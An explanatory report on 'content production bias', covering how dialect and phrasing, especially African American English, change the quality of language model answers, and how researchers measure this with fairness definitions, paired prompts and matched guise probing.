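# Content production bias: how dialect and phrasing change what language models give their users

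## What content production bias means

A tenant who wants help from a chatbot might type, "My landlord regularly keeps people's deposits and he never gave mine back. What can I do?" Another tenant with the same problem might type, "My landlord be keeping people deposits and he ain't never gave mine back. What can I do?" Both messages contain the same facts and ask for the same help, but the grammar differs because the second tenant writes in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

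Researchers who study fairness in machine learning use the term "content production bias" for systematic differences in vocabulary, grammar, structure and meaning between the texts that different groups of users produce. By extension, the term also covers the unequal results when a system handles those texts, as when one tenant gets the legal deadline for returning a deposit and another gets only the advice to talk to the landlord. The extended sense matters most for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a user's writing is often the only information the system receives about the user.

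### Where the term comes from

The term began as a warning to people who study social media. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) reviews what can go wrong when researchers draw conclusions about the world from posts, searches and other online traces, for example when they measure public opinion from tweets or track a disease through the symptoms people mention online. Microsoft Research listed an earlier version in 2017. The paper defines data bias as "a systematic distortion in the sampled data that compromises its representativeness", and it uses "bias" mainly in the statistical sense, without implying discrimination.

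Their catalogue includes content production biases, which are biases in user behaviour that appear as "lexical, syntactic, semantic, and structural differences in the content generated by users". Lexical differences are in word choice, and syntactic differences are in grammar. Semantic differences are in meaning, including what people choose to write about. For example, Olteanu and a different set of co-authors had found that African Americans were more likely than others to use the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter. Structural differences are roughly differences in form, such as length and layout.

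The same paper illustrates the worry with an invented case. A researcher wants to know how common dyslexia is in different regions and counts writing errors in social media posts. The count will depend on how much care people take on that site, whether the site has a spell-checker, and how users expect each other to write there. If the researcher first runs a program that corrects spelling, the pattern of interest disappears. These problems weaken the researcher's conclusion, but they don't give any user a worse service.

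Olteanu and colleagues also treat bias as relative. A researcher detects it by comparing two datasets, which can differ systematically even when the same people wrote both. So the term does not imply that one group writes normally and another deviates. They touch on the consequences for users in a single sentence, which says that these differences affect automatic tasks such as identifying a text's language, filtering content and classifying users.

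*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2021) brought the term into the fairness literature. Content production bias is item 11 in its list of biases in data. The survey uses Olteanu and colleagues' definition, but reorders the four adjectives and drops the reference to behaviour. The three-sentence entry gives the definition, cites one study of how language use differs by gender and age, and adds that language use also differs across and within countries and populations.

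The remark has no citation, but Olteanu and colleagues make nearly the same one and cite studies. Mocanu and colleagues mapped the languages people use in different countries, and found that the mix changes with the seasons and varies even between neighbourhoods of one city. Blodgett and colleagues found variation across racial and ethnic groups. Only the second study applies to the two tenants, because Mocanu's team studied which language people write in, not how they write a language they share.

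Later surveys have added little. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, restore the reference to behaviour and move the entry from biases in data to a group they call human bias, alongside historical bias and self-selection bias. Their one example is a 2012 study by Cécile Paris and two colleagues, who found significant differences in language between two social media communities. They complain, with some justification, that almost no earlier survey looks closely at how bias affects users' experience, but their own two-sentence entry on content production bias doesn't discuss this either.

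### The study of age and gender

The one study that Mehrabi and colleagues cite, *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues, 2013), is mainly about age. A follow-up that used the same data, *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014), describes how the team built the dataset. They sampled Dutch Twitter users in autumn 2012 and hired annotators to determine each person's sex and age from tweets, Twitter profiles and outside accounts such as Facebook and LinkedIn. The annotators labelled more than 3,000 people.

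In the 2013 study, Nguyen's team then trained programs to predict a user's age from the tweets alone. The programs predicted an age category, a life stage and an exact age in years, and they beat human guessers on all three. Both programs and humans did badly on older people, because most of the change in writing happens at young ages. According to TIME's *Niiiiiiiiice*, a news report on the study, younger users wrote more about themselves, put more words in capitals and stretched words for emphasis. The words "school", "I" and "haha" were among the best clues to youth. Older users wrote longer words and longer tweets, with more prepositions, links and hashtags. Nguyen told TIME that these variables barely change after about age 30.

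The gender findings are more limited. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen et al., 2015), a survey of research on language and social groups, cites two from the 2013 study: women used more first-person singular pronouns, and men posted more links.

The study is solid evidence that groups write differently, but only for one language and one platform. Its data also come from a single moment. If teenagers in 2012 stretched their vowels more than forty-year-olds did, they may have stopped as they grew up, or their whole generation may have kept the habit, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The study did not include a system that serves users, so it provides no evidence about whether anyone got a worse answer because of how they wrote.

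### Averages with wide overlap

The 2014 follow-up is more useful as a caution. Nguyen and colleagues put the tweets of 200 of the same users into an online game, where players guessed each writer's sex and age. After cleaning, they had 41,989 guesses, about 210 for each Twitter user. The majority of players got the writer's sex wrong for 16 per cent of the users, and for 10.5 per cent of the users an automatic classifier was wrong as well.

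A 16-year-old boy wrote tweets full of hearts and endearments, and 77 per cent of the 181 players who saw them took him for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends on Twitter, and the researchers suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs. Only 46 per cent of players recognised a 40-year-old woman as a woman; she had joked about falling on her face and about the fall of the Dutch cabinet. Across all 200 users, men and women overlapped widely in the share of players who guessed "male". More than half of these users were under 20, so the exact percentages may not hold for adults.

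Some apparent group differences also turn out to reflect other factors. In *Computational Sociolinguistics*, Nguyen and her co-authors describe a reanalysis of a well-known collection of blogs. Features that had seemed to distinguish male from female bloggers lost their predictive power once the researchers accounted for the bloggers' occupations.

Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and those who speak it use its features to different degrees, often more with friends than in a job application. One study in that survey found that the features thought to make up a social dialect occur together less consistently than linguists usually assume. A statement about "AAE writers" therefore describes either an average or texts with certain features, and it is not a basis for guessing about a particular person.

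### Dialect, register and standard variety

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, shared by a regional or social group. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) uses the word broadly, to cover regional varieties, national varieties such as Australian English, and varieties tied to social groups. Its examples include "I might could help you with that", which people say in the southern United States and several other places, and "Inside tent can not see leh!" from Singapore. Speakers of the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese cannot understand each other, so Joshi and colleagues warn that data for one dialect may be of little use for another.

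The standard variety of a language is the one that schools, publishers and governments favour. In the United States this is Standard American English. It is called standard because of its status, not because its grammar is more correct or logical. Sociolinguists have found that people tend to use non-standard forms most in adolescence and standard language most in adulthood, because adults want others to take them seriously at work.

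Register is the way of speaking or writing that suits a situation, and it can be formal or casual, direct or hedged. One person uses several registers in a day, and every dialect has its own range of them, so a message can be casual in Standard American English or formal in African American English (AAE). Readers often confuse dialect with register and take AAE for careless standard English.

AAE has rules, and speakers agree on what breaks them. Four features that often appear in writing show how this works.

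- *Habitual "be".* "He be keeping deposits" means that he does it regularly. A speaker would not use it for a single event going on at this moment. For the second tenant the distinction has some legal interest, because a landlord who makes a practice of keeping deposits is in a different position from one who did it once.
- *Absent "is" and "are".* "He keeping my deposit" means that he is keeping it now. Speakers can leave the verb out roughly where standard English allows a contraction. "He's keeping it" can become "he keeping it", but "that's what he is" cannot become "that's what he", just as nobody writes "that's what he's".
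- *Negative concord.* In "he ain't never gave nobody nothing", the negation spreads through the clause and the sentence still counts as negative once. Standard Spanish has a similar rule.
- *Stressed "been".* "I been paid him", with the stress on "been", means "I paid him a long time ago". The stress is lost in writing, and a reader who does not know the form may take the sentence to mean that the writer has received money.

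The last feature shows that dialect can affect more than tone. Someone who reads "I been paid him" by the rules of standard English misunderstands who paid whom.

### Different writing and unequal answers

The surveys define content production bias as a property of data, namely that texts from one group differ from texts from another. Whether a user is worse off depends on how the system responds to the text. Texts can differ between groups without leaving any user worse off, and the reverse is also possible.

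Suppose the chatbot gives the two tenants in the earlier example the same deadline, the same draft letter and the same address for the small claims court. There is still content production bias in the original sense, because their messages differ as much as before, but neither tenant has lost anything. Now suppose two people send word-for-word the same question about what salary to ask for, and one of them has mentioned earlier in the conversation that she is a woman. If the chatbot suggests a lower figure to her, it has treated them unequally even though they wrote the same question.

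This report is mostly about the cases in between, where the difference in writing causes the difference in response. To show such a case, a researcher has to observe the system, because evidence that teenagers write "haha" only shows how they write, not how the system responds to it.

The literature on dialects is closer to this question than the general fairness surveys. Joshi and colleagues collect examples from many tasks in which language systems perform worse on dialect text. Programs that identify the language of a text do worse on AAE, and hate speech detectors are more likely to flag it. Popular models score lower on a standard set of language-understanding tests when the sentences are in AAE, and machine translation gets markedly worse for dialects of Portuguese and Bengali. Automatic summaries of several documents may lean towards the majority dialect. Most of these results come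 from systems older or narrower than a present-day chatbot, so they show that the problem is common but not how large it is now.

Joshi and colleagues add a reason why developers could miss this bias. Most claims about a model's skill in English rest on tests written mainly in Standard American English, such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions that developers long used to compare models. A model could score high on such a test and much lower on the same questions in another dialect.

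Responding differently to a dialect or phrasing is a problem when the answer becomes less accurate, less complete or less respectful. A chatbot that answers a casual message casually may be doing what the user wants.

### How a language model gets from a request to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common word such as "landlord" is typically a single token. A spelling that was rare in the text developers used to build the token list, such as "finna" (AAE for "about to"), may break into several tokens.

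For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "My landlord kept my", for instance, the token "deposit" might get a probability of 0.4 and "giraffe" a probability near zero. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete.

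The probabilities come from training on an enormous quantity of text from web pages, books and other sources. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability. The procedure doesn't separate what a writer meant from how the writer put it. "Keeps" and "be keeping" are different tokens, so the probabilities of everything that follows can differ. If AAE mostly appears in the training text next to certain topics or attitudes, the model can pick up that association along with the grammar.

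A model with only this training continues text, and a continuation need not be a helpful answer. Developers therefore add preference training. In its common form, people look at two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number, a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the usual formula gives the probability that a person prefers A as

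1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If A leads by one point, it is about 73 per cent. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Raters' preferences about ways of writing can therefore affect the scores and, through them, the chatbot's answers.

### Three kinds of harm

Unequal responses can hurt people in different ways, and evidence for one kind of harm is not evidence for the others.

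Demeaning portrayal is the harm of depicting a group in a stereotyped or insulting way. A chatbot does this harm if it tries to answer the second tenant in AAE and produces a caricature, even if the legal advice is sound. Joshi and colleagues cite one study in which native speakers rated ChatGPT's answers and found both stereotyping and poorer quality in its responses to non-standard varieties of English.

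Unequal allocation occurs when a system helps to decide who gets something, such as a job, a loan or a flat. If a letting agency uses a language model to rank applications, and the model ranks the second tenant lower because of her grammar, she may lose a home. The agency is the model's user, so she can be harmed without ever using it herself.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. The second tenant suffers it if her answer leaves out the deadline, is based on a misreading of "I been paid him", or has a condescending tone that puts her off asking again. Each instance may be small, but the harm falls on the person using the system and can recur with every question she asks.

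Content production bias is also hard for users to notice, because each sees only their own answer and not the one given to someone who wrote differently. Comparing real conversations does not solve this, because people who write differently also tend to ask about different things. Researchers therefore often compare a model's responses to paired prompts, which have the same meaning and differ only in dialect, register or phrasing.

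## How it differs from bias in tabular data

Computer scientists developed most of the theory of machine-learning fairness for tabular data, such as a bank's loan records, where each person has a row and the columns hold fixed fields such as age, income and sex. Some of that theory carries over to the two tenants and their chatbot, but much of it depends on columns that a conversation does not have.

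*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the standard problem with four symbols. For the bank, the symbols mean the following:

- X is the set of features, such as income and past loans.
- A is the protected attribute, a recorded group such as sex or race. In the simplest case its value is 0 or 1.
- Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not.
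- Ŷ is the prediction. The bank lends when Ŷ = 1.

### Definitions of fairness for tables

Demographic parity holds when the bank approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 80 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1 would repay. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would lend to exactly those people and would break demographic parity. A careless bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to 60 people in group 0 who would repay and to 60 people chosen at random from group 1, about 24 of whom would default. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections to demographic parity, and add that the second situation can arise naturally when a bank has little data on one group.

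They propose equalised odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the bank to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. A bank with perfect foresight meets this requirement, but one that approves 72 of the 80 people who would repay in group 0 (90 per cent) and 42 of the 60 in group 1 (70 per cent) does not. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would repay.

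An auditor can check either definition with three columns of data, group membership (A), the true outcome (Y) and the prediction (Ŷ), without access to the model. But Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even when the use of group membership seems fair in only one of them.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a definition that applies to one person at a time. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group:

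P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the chance of decision y for a person with features x and group a. The right side is the chance for that same person if her group had been a′. To compute the right side, researchers first write down a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which fields influence which. They estimate the person's hidden traits from her record, then change her group in the model. Finally, they recompute every feature that the group influences, and then the prediction.

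"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, a careful driver from that group pays more than she would have if she had belonged to another group and therefore driven a blue car. The price is unfair to her, even though the insurer never used race. In the simplest version of the model, the insurer can remove the unfairness by adding race to the calculation, because the formula can then subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race.

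### COMPAS, Adult and German Credit

Researchers have tested these definitions on a few tables. The three they used most up to 2021 were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and all three have serious flaws.

The Adult dataset comes from a US census survey of March 1994. Its target variable is whether a person earned more than $50,000, which hardly anybody needs to predict. The threshold is also arbitrary, and moving it can change a model's measured fairness a lot.

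COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the dataset from records of people the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Y is supposed to record whether the person committed another crime within two years, but the records only show arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence, Y misses more of the white defendants' crimes and makes Black defendants look riskier by comparison. A predictor could then satisfy equalised odds on this dataset and still be unfair to Black defendants.

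In the German Credit dataset, which covers loans from 1973 to 1975, the problem is the protected attribute, sex. The table combines sex and marital status in one field, and a single code covers both women who were married, separated or divorced and men who were single, so nobody can tell an applicant's sex from that code. The original documentation described the coding incorrectly, and researchers kept using sex as the protected attribute for years after a correction appeared.

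### What changes when the input is a message

The second tenant doesn't fill in a form when she asks about her deposit, so the chatbot receives no value for A. A company that wanted to know her group would have to ask her or guess, mostly from the way she writes.

Y is missing as well. The chatbot could answer her question well by explaining the deadline, drafting a letter, or asking which state she lives in. Details such as the length of the deadline can be right or wrong, but the answer as a whole has no true value to compare it with. And because Ŷ is now several paragraphs of text, there is no approval rate. Refusals are an exception, because a chatbot either helps or declines, and an auditor can compare refusal rates much like loan approval rates. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, counts refusals and deflections among the things fairness tests should cover. For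 the rest of the output, *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that it is often unclear how the text translates into harm or benefit. A shorter answer, for example, may have left out the deadline, or it may just be easier to use.

The person affected is often different too. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced the terms first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the user in the chat, and third-person fairness, meaning fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. Most earlier work dealt with third-person fairness, but people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The same chat can involve both kinds. If Lakisha asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, the quality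 of the letter affects Emily and her prospective employer as well as Lakisha.

The user is better off than the loan applicant in one way, because she can ask again. But she has to know that the first answer was poor, and the people who most need to be told the legal deadline are the least likely to notice that it is missing.

### How writing reveals a group

The most obvious way to prevent bias in a table is to delete column A. Kusner and colleagues call this fairness through unawareness, and the red car example shows how it can fail. This approach fails more easily with writing, because the information about the writer's group is spread over many words.

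Suppose 10,000 people write to a chatbot and 1,000 of them belong to a certain group. Three markers, such as a spelling, a verb form and a turn of phrase, each appear in half of the group's messages and a tenth of everyone else's, so each is five times as likely in the group's writing. Suppose also that, both within the group and among everyone else, using one marker doesn't make a writer more or less likely to use another.

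All three markers appear together in ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ of the group's 1,000 messages, or 125, and in one thousandth of the other 9,000, or 9. So 125 of the 134 messages with all three markers, about 93 per cent, come from the group.

A quicker way to get there is with odds. Before anyone sees the message, the odds that the writer belongs to the group are 1 to 9. Each marker multiplies them by five:

1/9 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/9

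One marker raises the probability from 10 per cent to 36 per cent, two raise it to 74 per cent, and three raise it to 93 per cent. The calculation doesn't use a "group" field, so deleting that field changes nothing. If the company also removed one of the three markers from every message, the other two would still give a probability of 74 per cent.

Real markers aren't independent. Someone who writes "he ain't never" is also more likely to leave out "is", and if the three markers always occurred together, seeing all of them would give the same 36 per cent as seeing one. But a real message may contain many more than three cues. The 93 per cent applies only to messages with all three markers. Another 125 of the group's messages have none and look like most other people's, so the writers who use the most features of the dialect are the easiest to identify.

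The model can do this harm without estimating anyone's group. It may respond directly to the phrase "be keeping", although researchers have also found they can recover a writer's dialect from a model's internal state. In either case, deleting a group label doesn't protect the tenant.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tried something close to deleting the label from text, using classifiers that estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance. When they replaced every identity word on a list with the same placeholder, the two sentences became identical and so did their scores. The method can't handle a pair like "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where "church" and "temple"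 also reveal the group. Garg and colleagues note that a classifier may still discriminate through other signals.

A filter can mask words that name the people a comment is about. The writer's dialect is harder to mask, because some of its markers are not words. In "he keeping my deposit", the marker is a missing verb, so a filter has nothing to replace.

### Measuring the gap with paired prompts

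Without A and Y, researchers can still compare the answers to two versions of one request. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapt counterfactual fairness to open-ended answers by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. When race or gender is irrelevant to the task, they want the model's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone to have about the same distribution for both prompts. The wording can differ, since two answers can give the same advice in different words. No general formula extracts the conclusions and tone from a text, so they use a quality score as a stand-in.

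The same approach works for dialect. For n pairs, the mean difference in quality is

D = (1/n) × Σ [q(sᵢ) − q(dᵢ)]

where sᵢ is the standard version of request i, dᵢ is the dialect version, and q is the average score of the answers to it. Here is an invented set of five pairs, scored from 0 to 10.

| Request | Standard English | AAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a deposit back | 8 | 6 | 2 |
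| A rash that won't heal | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A cover letter | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Homework on fractions | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Overtime missing from a payslip | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The differences add up to 5, so D = 1. On average, the AAE version gets an answer one point worse. The average doesn't show that the two legal problems account for the whole gap and the other three differences cancel out.

Garg and colleagues used absolute differences, which average 1.4 in the example. This average measures how much the phrasing matters regardless of which side gains, while D shows which side loses. Absolute differences need care with chatbots, whose answers vary at random. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request that gets an answer about education half the time and engineering the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another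 quarter the reverse will happen. These random differences cancel out in a signed average but not in an absolute one, which can therefore show a gap where none exists. Sending the same prompt twice and measuring how far the scores differ gives a sensible baseline.

Five pairs are also too few to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. With this much spread, the 95 per cent confidence interval for D runs from about −1 to 3. With 100 pairs and the same spread, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.3.

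A person or a model has to score the answers. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model grade them on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. If the grader sees the user's prompt, the prompt can influence the grade. Demir and colleagues found that one reward model, Skywork, scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Also, the usual training formula for reward models depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding three points to the score of every answer to the AAE prompt would therefore not change the formula's result, but it would shift D by three.

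One remedy is to score both answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary. In a dialect test, graders could judge both answers against the standard version of the request, or use a fixed checklist of points, such as whether the answer gives the deadline and names the right court.

Sometimes the answers should differ. Garg and colleagues call pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" asymmetric counterfactuals. Only the first is a common insult, so their toxicity scores should differ. If the second tenant asked for help with a wedding toast for her cousin, a good answer would probably keep her way of speaking, so it should be worded differently from the first tenant's but be equally good.

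### When two prompts are the same request

In a table, a researcher can change "female" to "male" in one cell and leave the rest of the row alone. Dialect in a message is harder to isolate because rewording can also change the meaning or formality. For example, "My landlord be keeping people deposits" describes a habit. The standard version "My landlord keeps people's deposits" preserves that meaning but marks it less clearly, while "My landlord is keeping people's deposits" suggests that he is doing it now. "My landlord has a practice of withholding tenants' deposits" makes the habit clear but is more formal. If a chatbot answers that last version better than the original, the cause could be the grammar, the formality, or the word "withholding", which is common in legal texts.

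Linguists have argued since the 1970s about whether different forms can have the same meaning. William Labov, a founder of the study of language and social groups, described a linguistic variable as different ways of saying "the same" thing. The idea works well for pronunciation. Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, objected that words and grammatical constructions each have their own meaning, so changing the grammar may also change the meaning. Christensen and Jensen, in the *Introduction* to a book on variation in grammar, describe three responses. Some linguists could study only the few forms that everyone accepts as synonyms. Others count only contexts in which two forms do the same job in the conversation. Still others drop the requirement of equal meaning and study how the differences in meaning are distributed.

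Paired prompts rely on the second approach. "I been paid him" and "I paid him a long time ago" serve the same purpose in a message about a debt, which is enough to test whether the chatbot gives the right advice, but perhaps not its tone.

Social scientists who use texts in experiments have the same problem. According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), researchers can usually assign only whole texts at random, even when they want to study one feature of the text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a way to alter a chosen feature through a language model's internal representations, but reports that such edits are rarely "surgical" and tend to disturb related features.

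Researchers check, with varying rigour, that the dialect and standard versions of a text mean the same thing. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Across 429 aligned sentences, versions in five dialect conditions were closer to the Standard American English versions than control texts, including translations, were. This is good evidence against gross mismatches, but the check might miss a rewrite of "I been paid him" that reverses who paid, since almost all the words would be the same.

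The team behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) went further. They started from 17,495 real AAE tweets, had a Gemini model translate each into standard English, and had it translate the result back into AAE. The process failed for 16 tweets, which left 17,479. Then they asked other models to label each version as positive, negative or neutral. If the label changes between the original tweet and its round-trip copy, which are both in AAE, the translation may have altered the meaning. One of their measures therefore counts only tweets whose label survived the round trip and whose round-trip copy native speakers had judged natural:

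P(label of AAE = label of standard | label of AAE = label of round-trip AAE)

For Gemma 3, the AAE and standard labels agreed in 84.9 per cent of all pairs and 86.6 per cent of the filtered pairs, with a margin of about three points on the second figure. Faulty translation therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement. The filter probably also favours tweets with an obvious sentiment, which would raise agreement on its own.

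Three native speakers of AAE also judged whether the original and the standard version meant the same thing in a sample of 2,000 pairs. All three gave the same answer, whether yes or no, for 91.3 per cent of the pairs. They disagreed about the rest, so some doubt about meaning will remain however carefully anyone writes the pairs. Researchers have also disputed whether one widely used set of paired tweets is suitable for this purpose.

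Other teams start from standard English and produce the AAE version. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), researchers told a small GPT-5 model to translate "literally", without adding or rephrasing anything. They assembled 14,440 prompts from 546 translated pieces. One native speaker checked every piece, so there is no way to measure how often a second would have disagreed. Artificial AAE may also understate the effect of dialect, since *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier studies in which it produced smaller effects than real AAE. Real tweets, however, bring in Twitter's topics and casual tone, so researchers have to choose between natural text and tight control.

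A third version of each prompt helps separate dialect from register. Suppose formal standard English gets an average score of 8.1, casual standard English 7.9 and casual AAE 6.8. Then formality accounts for about 0.2 points and dialect for about 1.1. The tenant who writes casual AAE still loses the full 1.3 points compared with someone who writes formal standard English.

Even perfectly paired prompts miss part of content production bias, which includes differences in what people write about, because they hold the subject constant by design. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant gap in quality when they changed only the user's name, but they acknowledge a related limit. Since they used the same prompt with every name, their method could not detect any effect of writing style or choice of topic.

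### Tables contain proxies too

Much of this may be familiar to people who work on loans or insurance. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of zip codes, which can lead to racial discrimination in lending because people of different races often live in different areas. Hardt and colleagues call features that predict the protected attribute "redundant encodings", and reject unawareness because of them. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) adds height to the list of proxies, and notes that even study time or past health care can depend on the protected attribute. An analyst with a zip code, a first name and a shopping history could repeat the three-marker calculation and get the same 93 per cent.

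Leakage of group membership and missing group labels are both differences of degree. A message tends to hold more cues to a person's group than a loan application does, and nobody has a full list of them. Tabular data can lack group labels too. The German Credit dataset, for example, has no usable record of sex, while a chatbot company could collect labels by asking volunteers to state their group. The person affected by a tabular system can also be its user, as when a music service picks songs from a table of that person's listening habits.

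Counterfactual definitions of fairness had problems before chatbots. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies Kusner and colleagues' definition must first decide which imagined world counts as close to the real one. Garg and colleagues mention a deeper worry, that race is a social construct and it may make no sense to change a person's race while keeping the rest of her life the same. Kusner and colleagues' definition also requires more than flipping one cell, because in their example the colour of the car has to change as well. Flipping only that cell is a crude test but easy in a table, whereas with dialect even the crude test requires someone to rewrite the message.

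Bias in open-ended answers differs in kind from bias in tabular data because there is no correct outcome. This difference comes from the open-ended output, not the text input. A toxicity classifier takes text as input but still has a true label Y and a predicted label Ŷ, so equalised odds applies to it unchanged. Hardt and colleagues allow the input X to be anything, even an image. When a system writes an answer instead of making a decision, false positives and false negatives are undefined, and someone has to define a good answer before anyone can measure who gets one.

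The inputs also differ in kind. A bank can drop the postcode from an application and the applicant is still asking for the same loan. In the tenant's message, the same words carry both the dialect cue and the request. The "be" in "be keeping" marks her dialect and also tells the reader that the landlord does this regularly. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not influence. A bank may have a few such features, but a person's background can influence any word she chooses, so a chatbot that followed this rule could use almost none of her message.

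## How models judge the person behind a dialect

People also hear a request and a dialect in the same words, and researchers found a way to separate the two long before chatbots existed. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues in Montreal played students recordings of people reading the same passage in French or English, and asked them to rate each speaker's personality. The students didn't know that they were hearing each bilingual speaker twice, in a French "guise" and an English one. If they rated the same person's two guises differently, the language had to be the cause. Both French-speaking and English-speaking students tended to rate the English guises higher.

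Linguists later used this matched guise technique on dialects. In a 2022 experiment by Sharese King and colleagues, people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. Listeners judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in Standard American English.

Tests of rental housing provide evidence of how such attitudes affect people outside the laboratory. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, regularly sent people of different backgrounds to view rental properties, and the minority testers often fared worse. According to *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes*, testers then began to telephone landlords for appointments, and landlords turned minority callers away far more often than white callers, although they had only heard them speak. In the late 1990s the linguist John Baugh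 made such calls himself in Standard American English, AAE and Chicano English. His AAE and Chicano English calls were less successful in mostly white areas than in mostly Black or Mexican American ones. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed two researchers who built on this work. They pointed out that landlords in these telephone studies offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information about the flats, often before asking about their finances.

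### Matched guise probing

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had language models judge speakers by their dialect, as a listener would. They call this method matched guise probing. *Nature* published a version of the paper later that year, and most research on how models judge dialect speakers now builds on it.

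The method needs pairs of texts that mean the same in two dialects. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in AAE with translations into standard English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be. The sentence never mentions race. Then they read off the probability the model gives to a particular next word, for example "lazy" or "intelligent", and compare the two versions:

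association(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(x | dᵢ) / p(x | sᵢ) ]

Here x is the word, n is the number of pairs, dᵢ is the sentence with the AAE text of pair i, and sᵢ is the sentence with the standard text. A positive result means the model connects the word more with AAE than with standard English, and a negative result means the opposite. Here is an invented example with three pairs and the word "lazy".

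| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after standard English | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.0 | 1.10 |

The logs average 0.27. Since e^0.27 is about 1.31, "lazy" is typically 31 per cent more probable after the AAE version.

Taking the logarithm gives equal weight to a doubling and a halving. If the probability doubles in one pair and halves in another, the plain average of the ratios is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, which looks like an association with AAE. The logs are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. Dividing the two probabilities also removes the effect of how common a word is, because a model that gives "lazy" a high probability after any text will do so in both the numerator and the denominator.

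The score is relative, so it doesn't mean the model would call the writer lazy. In the first pair, the probability of "lazy" rose from 0.4% to 0.6%, and a chatbot writing a full answer would almost certainly have chosen another word both times.

The wording of the unfinished sentence can change the result unpredictably, so the team averaged over several wordings. They also repeated everything with 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. For these, they averaged a word's probability over the AAE tweets and over the standard ones, then took the log of the ratio of the two averages. This comparison is less controlled because the two sets of tweets may cover different topics, but people who write in different dialects often do write about different topics. Both comparisons gave broadly the same results, and the paper's main figures combine them.

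### Adjectives from the 1930s

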